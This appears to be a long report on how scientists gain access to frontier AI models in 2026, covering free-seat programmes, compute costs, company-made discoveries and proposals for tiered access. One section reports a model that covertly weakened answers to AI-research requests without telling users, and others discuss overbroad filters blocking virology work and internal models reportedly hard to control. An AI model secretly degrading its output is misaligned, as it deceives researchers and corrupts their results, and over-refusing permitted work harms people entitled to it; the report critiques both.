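OpenAI's offer is larger. In July, its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promised 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access. Within two weeks, OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications requesting up to 65,000 seats in total. It stopped taking direct applications, opened a waitlist and filled the first 10,000 seats by lottery. If all 65,000 people were eligible, each had about a 15% chance of getting one of those first seats.

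In November OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers. Each of the 50,000 new grants covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, so this round alone could reach 150,000 people. They get ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary paid subscription, and training in using it for research.

OpenAI also replaced the lottery with a queue. Applications opened on 23 November, and eligible people already on the waitlist were due to get instructions before then. A lottery gives the same chance to someone who hears of the offer on the last day as to someone who hears on the first, whereas a queue favours researchers with good internet connections and professional contacts. OpenAI may have preferred the queue because 50,000 grants seemed enough for everyone likely to apply, in which case the order would hardly matter. If demand is higher, the August lottery was fairer by the standard of equal opportunity.

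OpenAI has published a map of waitlist signups by country, which shows where people want access but not who received it. The length of the grants is also unclear. *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that access would be free through 2027, but *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) found no duration in the terms on OpenAI's page in September. A group that builds its analysis around ChatGPT needs to know whether it will have to pay for the final year of a three-year project.

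### Public computing

The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and companies that included OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives researchers and teachers at American institutions time on supercomputers and cloud services, along with data and some access to models. Several hundred projects have used it. Researchers apply for a computing allocation rather than a personal subscription, so they can train their own models or study the internals of open-weight ones, which a chatbot seat doesn't allow.

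Britain has a similar scheme, the AI Research Resource, for researchers based in the country. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The scheme allocates time through separate calls, each with its own rules and deadlines. One of these, a cloud computing pilot with the Hartree Centre, had closed by the time Lavinda looked at it in September 2026. In Canada, the Data Sciences Institute at the University of Toronto, a public university, runs a much smaller scheme that awards Claude credits lasting a year.

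| Programme | What recipients get | Who can apply | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Team plan for scientists | 10,000 seats, free or $15 a month | Leaders of academic and non-profit groups in countries where Anthropic offers the plan | 12 months |
| AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in Claude credits per project | Researchers worldwide, except residents of barred places | Six months in the rare-disease call; otherwise unstated |
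| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Free subscriptions for up to 200,000 people | Academic researchers worldwide | Reportedly through 2027 |
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Computing time, data and models | Researchers and teachers at US institutions | Unstated |
| UK AI Research Resource | Computing time | Researchers in the UK | Depends on the call |

A public supercomputer can't run Claude or GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the parameters. Its users have to choose open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimates are about four months behind the best closed ones, but no company can change or withdraw those models halfway through a project. National schemes also help only the countries that can afford them. A Liberian laboratory qualifies for neither of these two schemes, but it can apply for a seat from OpenAI or Anthropic.

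### From an award to its first use

An award does nothing for science until the recipient is free to use it. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, calls the gap between receiving an award and being free to use it the authorization gap. On 19 September 2026 she saved the public documents of 15 access programmes. She excluded three whose deadlines had passed and two whose pages did not mention AI. Anthropic and OpenAI ran six of the remaining ten. The others were the American pilot and schemes at Toronto, Stanford and a consortium in Connecticut. Each programme was then coded on ten points in two AI-assisted passes, each done without access to the other's answers.

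| Result for the ten programmes | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stated who may apply | 9 | 9 |
| Gave no duration | 6 | 6 |
| Reported no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| Did not state who is liable or accountable | 5 | 7 |
| Did not establish a direct path from award to intended use | 8 | 9 |

Each pass turned up only three hidden requirements across all ten programmes. Lavinda had expected many, such as steps that a researcher could complete only with help from a university office. Applicants could usually learn whether they qualified, but often not how long the access would last or who would be responsible for the students they added.

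The count of seven programmes with no measure of use is, if anything, too low. It excludes OpenAI's programme for academic researchers because the company had published general figures on how scientists use ChatGPT, but those figures did not cover the people who received its free seats. Only the Toronto and Connecticut schemes asked for or reported anything about their own recipients. A funder therefore can't find out from most of these programmes whether 10,000 free seats led to any research.

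The last row of the table is weaker evidence because it combines unclear cases with definite obstacles, and the two passes agreed on only five programmes. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.275 for this question, compared with 1 for duration. Only one pass recorded a definite obstacle, and only for Anthropic's plan for scientists.

That plan is also the subject of Lavinda's case study. Anthropic had awarded her a 25-seat workspace, which she wanted to share with students under her supervision. Her university's policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether the use was allowed and what approval it needed, and limited the request to published literature, public datasets and other unrestricted information. The system created a ticket automatically. Eighteen days later,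 nobody had sent her a decision, asked her a question or told her who was responsible. The university still had not replied when she published the study.

Lavinda chose this case herself and took part in it, so it shows how an award can stall but not how often this happens. Eighteen days is also a short wait for a university administration. The university had not refused, and it may have had good reasons to examine a contract that put students' work on a company's servers. The coding covers only ten programmes, most of them American, on a single day.

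Anthropic's terms make such delays more damaging. The 12 months start when the group signs up, whether or not the university has approved the plan. If nobody in the group uses Claude for 90 days in a row, Anthropic may end the discount. A group leader who waits three months for permission could lose the free seats before sending any requests, while a colleague who ignores the policy keeps them. Applicants for project credits must declare that they already have any consent their institution requires, which leaves the risk with the researcher.

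Some universities have removed most of this uncertainty. The University of Maryland's public guide, *Claude Team for Scientists*, explains who qualifies, how to apply and how the free workspace fits with the engineering school's Claude plan. A university with an AI office and a standing contract can put an award to use within days, but the first scientist to win one at a small college may have to find out who can approve it. Lavinda suggests that programmes publish how many awards are used, how long recipients take to start, whether the institution has cleared the use, whether the work continues after 90 days and who is accountable. Publishing this would be inexpensive, and the companies already hold much of the data.

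### Fifteen dollars a month and $2,400 a day

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Over 220 working days, that comes to $528,000. The table compares this figure with what outside scientists can get. The comparison is illustrative because the sums pay for different things.

| Use or award | Amount |
|---|---|
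| Anthropic premium seat for one year | $180 |
| Largest computing grant from Modal for one project | $2,000 |
| Computing for one protein target in Anthropic's tests | up to $10,000 |
| Largest AI for Science award | $50,000 |
| AI used by OpenAI's median researcher in 220 days | $528,000 |

Measured by price, the OpenAI researcher gets about 2,900 times as much computing as the scientist with a premium seat. This exaggerates the difference in use, because a subscription normally allows far more computing than its price would buy at list prices. In Parekh's comparison, a $200-a-month subscription allowed about $125 of computing in 36 hours, or about $83 a day. If a subscriber could keep that up, the median OpenAI researcher would use about 29 times as much. OpenAI also pays less than list price for its own models, and its staff do AI research, which may use more computing than most chemistry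 does. Even so, the largest AI for Science award would cover only 21 working days of the median OpenAI researcher's use.

Anthropic's protein-design tests show what this kind of spending can buy. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes runs in which Claude designed small proteins to attach to one of 15 targets, an early step in making some drugs. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Claude succeeded on 14 targets, and across them 354 of its 1,320 designs worked. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, 35.1% of its designs attached, compared with the field's typical 10–15%.

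For each target, Claude could use up to 2,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to run specialised protein models. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) puts the cost at up to $10,000 and acknowledges that the vast majority of protein designers could not afford it. That figure excludes the cost of running Claude itself, for which Anthropic set no token limit. Modal, the cloud company whose computers Anthropic used, offered AI for Science projects between $500 and $2,000 of computing each, at most a fifth of the maximum budget for one target.

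A better model would not have solved this problem. When both models worked on all their targets at once, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs attached, compared with 22.6% of Opus 4.8's, which was then on general sale. An academic with Opus 4.8 would have had most of Mythos Preview's benefit but little of the computing power. Public machines could help, because the specialised protein models are open source. The 2,500 chip-hours for one target would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about half an hour.

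Reducing the computing that the work needs helps even more people. In September Anthropic had an internal Claude model rewrite more than 30 open-source biology models, which now run about four times as fast on average, and published the code. If every part of a protein run sped up by that much, the $10,000 budget would fall to about $2,500. Nobody has to apply for the code or pass verification, and access doesn't expire after a year, so it may be more valuable to small laboratories than the seats. But it depends on Anthropic choosing to share what its internal model produced.

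### Unequal use between countries

Free seats most help people who already have a university account and a reliable connection, and who work in a language that the models handle well. Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* describes the preliminary 2026 report of a 40-member UN scientific panel. More than a billion people now use AI every week, but the panel found adoption in the global south "lagging far behind the global north". More than two billion people, almost a third of humanity, are offline. Few of them are working scientists, but universities in poorly connected regions have to rely on the same networks.

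The panel also found that AI tools exclude most of the world's languages or perform much worse in them. One machine translation from Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, changed intravenous antibiotics to "intravenous insecticides". A health researcher who interviews patients in Tigrinya may be unable to trust transcripts from even the best free subscription. Better tools would first require people to collect and check data in the language, and free seats and research credits don't fund that work.

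The panel warned that countries relying on foreign models and computers may gain access to AI while "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and ...". A donated seat involves this trade, since the donor chooses the model, the filters and the end date. The panel advises countries that lag behind to consider investing in data centres and reliable electricity. This is slow and expensive for a poor country, and a free subscription this year may well help its scientists more than a national computer in 2032, but it is still risky to plan a research system around the subscription.

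### What a cheap model can already do

Cheap access is better than it can look beside what OpenAI's researchers have. For a scientist who has had no help, the first $20 of AI each month may be worth more than the next $200. Chemists, for example, have to check whether they have made the compound they intended and how pure it is, and reading the raw files often requires the instrument maker's software. In Anthropic's chemistry test, Claude Opus 5, a model on general sale, worked from the files and a short prompt without that software. It returned the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%.

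The laboratory's own report took four days, mostly because samples wait in a queue. The analysis itself usually takes a chemist half an hour to an hour. This was one routine sample in a test by the company that sells the model, but the saving would matter most to a department with no specialist to do the analysis and no money for the software. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise also suggested that a model can partly substitute for a missing specialist.

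Cheap models can also partly make up for a poor library. If much of their value comes from finding the right information, as Zhang's team suspected, people without journal subscriptions or a librarian have the most to gain. But a subscription to a model doesn't give them the full text of paywalled papers, so they may have to rely on summaries they can't check.

The evidence is strongest for language. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* that scientists posted more papers after their writing began to show signs of AI use. The increase was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in a second language. More papers don't prove better science, and names are a crude guide to who speaks English. Still, the result suggests that an ordinary chatbot removes a real disadvantage, at least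 for people whose first language it can work in.

Some of this help doesn't depend on American companies. Constantinides and Quick, for example, paid five cents for the DeepSeek report on saponin. Price is no longer much of a barrier to using AI for translation, short programs and literature questions for anyone with a working internet connection.

The remaining gap matters more when researchers are competing to be first. A malaria group that analyses its samples twice as fast helps its patients just as much even if somebody at OpenAI works ten times as fast. But a mathematician with a free seat who hopes to be the first to prove a theorem has little chance against a company that can run thousands of agents on the same problem.

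## Discoveries made inside AI companies, and science's dependence on their models

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The problem is whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down, and the agents proved in 88 hours that these equations can. The agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so nobody outside the company could have tried the same thing.

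Several other major discoveries of 2026 also came from AI companies or their staff. They are a good test of the worry that epistemic power is concentrating, because they show who chose each question, who got the credit and who had to check the answer.

### How OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and they decided to try the model on all those still open. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem and let the agents run code and search a stored copy of the internet.

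Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group finished on 5 September. GPT-6 Astra, a model available to customers, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

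OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* That is 300 times the largest award in Anthropic's AI for Science programme. The model was not for sale, so even researchers with enough money could not have bought access. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrated the result, but called the use of a model that other mathematicians can't access "a major problem" for open science and equal opportunity.

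### The dispute with Tristan Buckmaster

OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The two had worked on closely related problems with several AI models, including OpenAI's. On 15 August they had proved that the equations for fluids without viscosity can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster had put drafts of this work into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. They published on 7 September, a day before OpenAI.

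The table sets out the main disagreements, as Live Science and OpenAI report them.

| Question | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI's proof also use an outside force? | Almost nobody else was working on this approach, so it was a "red flag" | Different groups of agents got every official version of the problem, including those that allow a force |
| Did the model learn from his drafts? | He asked twice about training and got no answer | Neither staff nor agents saw the pair's work before publication, but OpenAI "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use helped improve its models |
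| Did OpenAI try to exclude Alpöge? | Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice pushed to remove him as an author | Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory"; the company says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority |

Buckmaster says that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and isn't accusing anyone. He has asked for an independent investigation.

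OpenAI's explanation for the outside force is plausible. The official problem allows one, and Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had already developed the approach. OpenAI's paper cites their work. It is harder to judge whether the model learned from the drafts. KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, nothing Buckmaster typed into Codex in the previous two months could have influenced the model. If so, the model can't have learned from drafts of the August breakthrough, though it might have learned from earlier ones. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) found no proof that the pair's private work had trained the model.

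Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI, which is a party to it, controls most of the evidence, including the training data and the records of what its agents did. A university accused of taking a rival's idea would also hold its own records, but the rival would not normally have written the idea down in the university's software. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can trust these companies' tools with unpublished work.

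Both sides agree that the rumour came before OpenAI's effort, and OpenAI says the rumour helped inspire it. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising ideas, since a mere rumour can set off a huge AI effort to finish the work first. For example, a doctoral student might spend two years on a problem and mention her approach at a conference. If a company could then solve the problem in four days, she would have good reason to say nothing next time, even if no company had ever looked at her files.

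A company with a faster model can announce a result first, but mathematicians still judge whose ideas mattered, at least when those ideas have been published. OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim the prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

### Which discoveries used a model that outsiders could use

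The table covers the main cases of 2026. In at least two of them, outsiders could not use the model.

| Discovery | Company | Could outsiders use the same model? |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 | OpenAI | No, it was internal |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (July) | Anthropic | Yes, Claude Fable 5 |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September) | OpenAI | No, it was internal |
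| CRISPR-like DNA pattern in viruses (September) | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory (October) | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Anthropic | Unclear |

Smithsonian Magazine describes the Erdős and Jacobian results. Fable 5 was generally available, so another mathematician could have found the Jacobian counterexample before Alpöge did. However, Alpöge had colleagues who knew the model well and perhaps a larger budget for using it.

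On 20 November, Alpöge also released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. By his own account, he guided the approach, but Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. A named mathematician shares the credit for this proof with a model, but he works for the company that built it. Alpöge has contributed to at least four of the year's major results. He is plainly an exceptional mathematician, so his record can't show how much of the advantage comes from working at Anthropic.

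In October, OpenAI produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Five outside experts examined it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. This is the clearest finding about credit. Unlike Buckmaster's suspicions about training data, it can be checked without OpenAI's records, since anyone can compare the proof with the published literature.

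Biologists outside AI companies have less chance of keeping up. Anthropic opened its biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area in September. Claude will control robots there, and outside partners will do some of the work, according to Deutscher. The company told reporters that it isn't competing with drug or biotechnology companies. That statement doesn't cover university biologists, who compete to be first to make discoveries rather than products.

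The laboratory's first widely reported finding led to a dispute over who discovered it first. Anthropic said in September that its AI agents had discovered an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the repeating DNA in bacteria from which scientists developed a gene-editing tool. A researcher in Copenhagen says his unpublished doctoral work described it first, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

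Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, and Anthropic could easily have missed unpublished work in good faith. The unequal access is a stronger complaint. Anthropic's filters restrict virology, among other subjects, so an outside virologist who asked Fable 5.1 to help with a similar search might have got a weaker model instead. The filters may improve safety, but they also slow down people who compete with Anthropic's own laboratory.

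### Checking a proof and understanding it

The mathematical discoveries have concentrated verification less than any other part of epistemic power. Anyone with a Lean file can check it by computer, without trusting the company or having access to the model that wrote it. The Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, far too many for a person to read, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

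Researchers outside OpenAI have also checked and extended its results. In October OpenAI released a faster method for multiplying large grids of numbers, and outside researchers have since independently proved that it works, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge went further than OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes equations. On 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof that the equations can break down without any outside force, as Tao described in a blog post that month. OpenAI's lead was therefore short, but one of the two works at Anthropic, so the result is better evidence of competition between AI companies than of universities keeping up with them.

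A correct proof can still leave mathematicians with little understanding. Lean had confirmed that Buckmaster and Alpöge's August proof was correct, but Buckmaster found the AI's English explanation barely readable, Scientific American reported. They were still rewriting the explanation when they heard about OpenAI's interest, and they published before finishing.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration objecting to this kind of haste. Tao (2026) published it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They said that companies often announce solutions too quickly to explain the new ideas or cite earlier work. Solving famous problems used to be a sign that mathematicians had learned something, and the medallists fear that companies will produce answers without the learning. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration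 within a week.

Other mathematicians disagree about how new this is. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. A community can work through an AI's proof as it does these. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, writes that many mathematicians, including himself, care at least as much about solving problems as about the understanding that comes with it.

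Nguyen is right that people can study a published proof for as long as they need, but it is less clear who will do so. Universities mostly hire and promote people for new results, not for spending two years making an AI's proof readable, even though that work is valuable. If companies produce the new results and leave academics to explain them, anyone can still check the proofs, but the rewards will shift to the companies.

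### Experiments that depend on retired models

Verification is much less secure when the AI model is itself part of the experiment. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers from 2018 to 2026 in the main archive for natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The researchers used an open-weight AI model to list every model each paper used, and the lists were about 95% accurate in a sample of 100 papers they checked by hand. They then checked whether the companies still offered those models in June 2026.

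| Papers | Number | Share of papers using closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic | 20,575 | 100% |
| Used an OpenAI model | 19,619 | 95% |
| Used at least one version marked for retirement or already retired | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| Used at least one version that the company had shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every such closed model they used had been shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

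Nearly half of the papers since 2023 used one of these closed models. When a company shuts one down, nobody outside the company can exactly repeat the experiments that used it. The last row shows the most serious cases, where none of the work with those models can be rerun. A paper in the row above may have tested five models and lost access to only one.

Poor record-keeping makes the problem worse. Only 14% of mentions of closed models included the exact version. A researcher who later reads "GPT-4" can't tell which of several releases produced the result, even if the company still offers some of them.

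Dong and colleagues also measured how unequally institutions use each type of model. They used the Gini index, which is 0 if every institution accounts for the same share of use and close to 1 if a single institution accounts for nearly all of it.

| Type of model | When use began | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 0.98 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Open-weight models with up to 10 billion parameters | 0.95–0.99 | 0.82–0.83 |
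| Open-weight models with over 70 billion parameters | 0.95–0.99 | 0.90 |
| Older, smaller language models | about 0.81 (in 2018) | about 0.81 |

All these figures are high partly because large universities publish many more papers than small ones, and they would even if everyone had the same access. The older models are a reasonable baseline, since most researchers can download and run them cheaply. Closed models have almost reached that baseline. Use has therefore spread widely, while supply is concentrated in very few companies, above all OpenAI.

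Use of the largest open-weight models remains the most concentrated, probably because running them takes expensive hardware. In the same data, richer countries used open-weight models more, but a country's wealth was only weakly related to its use of closed models. A poor university may therefore find it easier to pay for access to an OpenAI model than to run a large open-weight one, even though OpenAI can withdraw that access.

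These figures come from a field that often studies the models themselves, so they probably overstate the dependence of other sciences. A chemist who used ChatGPT to write a program still has the program after the model is gone. Losing the model is a greater danger for a social scientist who used it to classify 50,000 interviews, because a new model might classify them differently.

Dong and colleagues present arguments, but no measurements, about blocked fields. They say that safety filters keep scientists in some fields from using the best models, which is well supported for virology and toxicology. They also say that the concentration in their data shows there is no adequate substitute. This doesn't follow, since a popular product can have good substitutes, and more papers in the archive used open-weight models than closed ones. Their claim that only large corporations can get access to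 unfiltered models overlooks the verification schemes that now admit some universities and non-profits, although those schemes leave some filters in place.

A company can also change an experiment that uses its model without retiring the model. Anyone who looked could notice the June shutdown of Fable 5 and the shifting refusal rates of Opus 5.5, but Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users were not supposed to see.

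### The hidden limit on AI research

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, readers found a paragraph in its 319-page system card about requests for help developing frontier AI models, such as help building the systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

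That is about one request in 3,300, but most of those requests would come from a small group of researchers. A hidden limit can also do more damage than a refusal. Suppose a university group asks Fable 5 to program a new training method, gets deliberately weakened code and finds that the method performs badly. The group might abandon a good idea and even publish the false result. Researchers couldn't tell which answers Anthropic had weakened, so they also had reason to doubt the ones it hadn't.

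Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Some of those who protested usually side with Anthropic on safety.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, as biology requests did, and developers using the model through their own software would get a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand people probing it for weaknesses. According to Anthropic, a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives.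 The company said that choosing the hidden safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

The explanation makes sense for stopping attackers, who learn from every refusal, but most of the people affected were presumably engineers and academics. After the change, they could again tell what they were getting, but they still didn't get the stronger model, and Anthropic warned that they might see more false positives for a while. Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusal.

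One argument for the restriction is safety, because a model that speeds up AI development could bring dangerous systems sooner. But Anthropic develops frontier models itself, so the restriction also protects its position against rivals. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company limiting the questions other scientists could pursue with its model while continuing to pursue them itself.

### Models that stay inside the company

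When a company keeps a model internal, only that company can choose which questions to pursue with it. In November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house. It also reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

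OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's reply matters for fairness as well as safety. A company that withholds a model because a stranger might use it to design a virus can reasonably let its own vetted staff use it. But if the company withholds the model because nobody can reliably control it, the model may be just as dangerous when staff use it to prove theorems or design drugs, so the company needs to explain why its own researchers may still use it.

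Models kept inside a company would probably widen the gap between the company and outside researchers that the Navier–Stokes result exposed. OpenAI solved the problem with a model still in training, eight days after training began. If such models usually reach the public a few months later, outside researchers will be beaten to some discoveries but will eventually get the same tool. If the models are never released, outsiders will get only the discoveries the company decides to publish. They could check a published proof, but they would not know which other questions the model had answered.

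### Who chooses the questions

The evidence that companies choose the research questions is mixed. Mathematicians had worked on Navier–Stokes for decades before the Clay Mathematics Institute named it a Millennium Prize Problem in 2000, so OpenAI didn't decide that it was important. But OpenAI did decide which of the available questions would get 10,000 agents, and it took agents away from the others when Navier–Stokes looked promising.

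That is still considerable power. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, came out three months before the Navier–Stokes result. According to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, the declaration warns that mathematics could lose control of its research agenda if commercial interests or technical feasibility decide what gets studied. A company that wants to show off a model has much more reason to pick a famous problem whose answer a computer can check than an obscure question that would help other mathematicians but make no headlines.

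Academic mathematics was hardly fair before AI companies arrived. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the Fields medallists about the companies' goals, but says the profession has not taken good care of its own students and ideas either. Prestigious departments and prize committees have always strongly influenced which problems are considered important.

Companies also choose which outsiders get to work with them. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him some models a few days before release and free access to its Pro models afterwards, though it has never paid him. Getting a model a few days early is a small advantage, but a Fields medallist like Gowers is much more likely to be offered it than a lecturer at a small college, so early access tends to go to people who already have influence.

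Science has long relied on a few huge instruments, and this is the best argument against alarm. No university could build another James Webb Space Telescope, but astronomers anywhere can propose observations, and panels of other astronomers choose among them without seeing the applicants' names. The teams that built the instruments got some reserved time, but most was open to competition. OpenAI's account of its internal model describes no similar process, and outside mathematicians could not apply to have the 10,000 agents work on a different problem.

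## Proposals for sharing access more fairly

Researchers and governments have suggested several ways to share access to the most capable AI models more fairly while still protecting against misuse. A company could block fewer topics, a regulator could control dangerous data instead of users, a public body could vet scientists, or countries could trade something of value for access.

### Blocking fewer topics

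The three tiers of BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, are also in effect a proposal for how companies could set filters. A company would refuse almost everyone's questions about the few catastrophic topics, answer questions about risky but useful methods only for verified researchers, and answer all other questions for everyone.

Suppose a virologist asks a model 100 questions in a week. Seventy concern ordinary biology, 28 concern dual-use methods and two concern the most dangerous topics. A filter covering all of virology could send all 100 to a weaker model. With a perfectly accurate narrow filter, she would get full answers to 70 before being verified and to 98 afterwards. The numbers are invented, and real filters make mistakes near the boundary, but Claude Opus 5.5 has already shown that a company can allow many more harmless questions without allowing more hazardous ones.

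The two questions that nobody may ask could be important to a vaccine developer, but she can still turn to colleagues, so this restriction is probably acceptable. The 28 questions that require verification are a bigger problem, because access to them is only as fair as the verification process. A virologist without an employer would be unable to pass it and could ask only the other 70.

Narrow filters also have no effect on open-weight models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the hazardous prompts.

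Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, also propose three tiers, but they sort whole AI systems instead of questions.

| Tier | Purpose | Who could use it | Could users download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
| AI for Exploration | Research and development below the frontier | Registered users, with stricter checks as capability rises | Sometimes |
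| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems | Vetted organisations with an approved purpose | No |

An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would score each system from 1 to 3 on its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the possible consequences in its field (*D*), and its declared use and safety record (*S*). The highest score decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

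A protein design tool might score 2 for capability, 1 for autonomy and 2 for use and safety, but 3 for its field, because Toh and Jain count biological design as high-consequence. That 3 would put it in the top tier. The rule is cautious with good reason, because a tool that can design a toxin is just as dangerous if it cannot act on its own. But the rule would also subject a specialised cancer-drug tool to the same checks as a frontier model.

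This plan would be much stricter for scientists than SecureBio's. Claude Fable 5 would presumably be in the top tier, so the retired virologist in Leeds could not use it even to translate a letter. The middle tier is for researchers, but by definition it excludes the best models. Toh and Jain accept that their plan concentrates capability in fewer hands, and hope that a broad middle tier and supervised frontier access for vetted researchers will limit the damage. They give a formula for reducing access as risk rises, but no values to put in it, so a regulator would still have to make the hardest choices.

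The more useful proposal is to take decisions about access away from developers. A public body could make those decisions and still assess individual questions instead of whole systems, which would keep frontier models open to people who want help with statistics or translation.

### Restricting dangerous data

Another approach is to control the data used to train biology models, without restricting most users. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. At a conference for the meeting's 50th anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help AI systems contribute to biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into five biosecurity data levels.

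| Level | Data | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | Gene sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Identity checks |
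| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people more contagious, more harmful or harder to treat | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Screening in advance |

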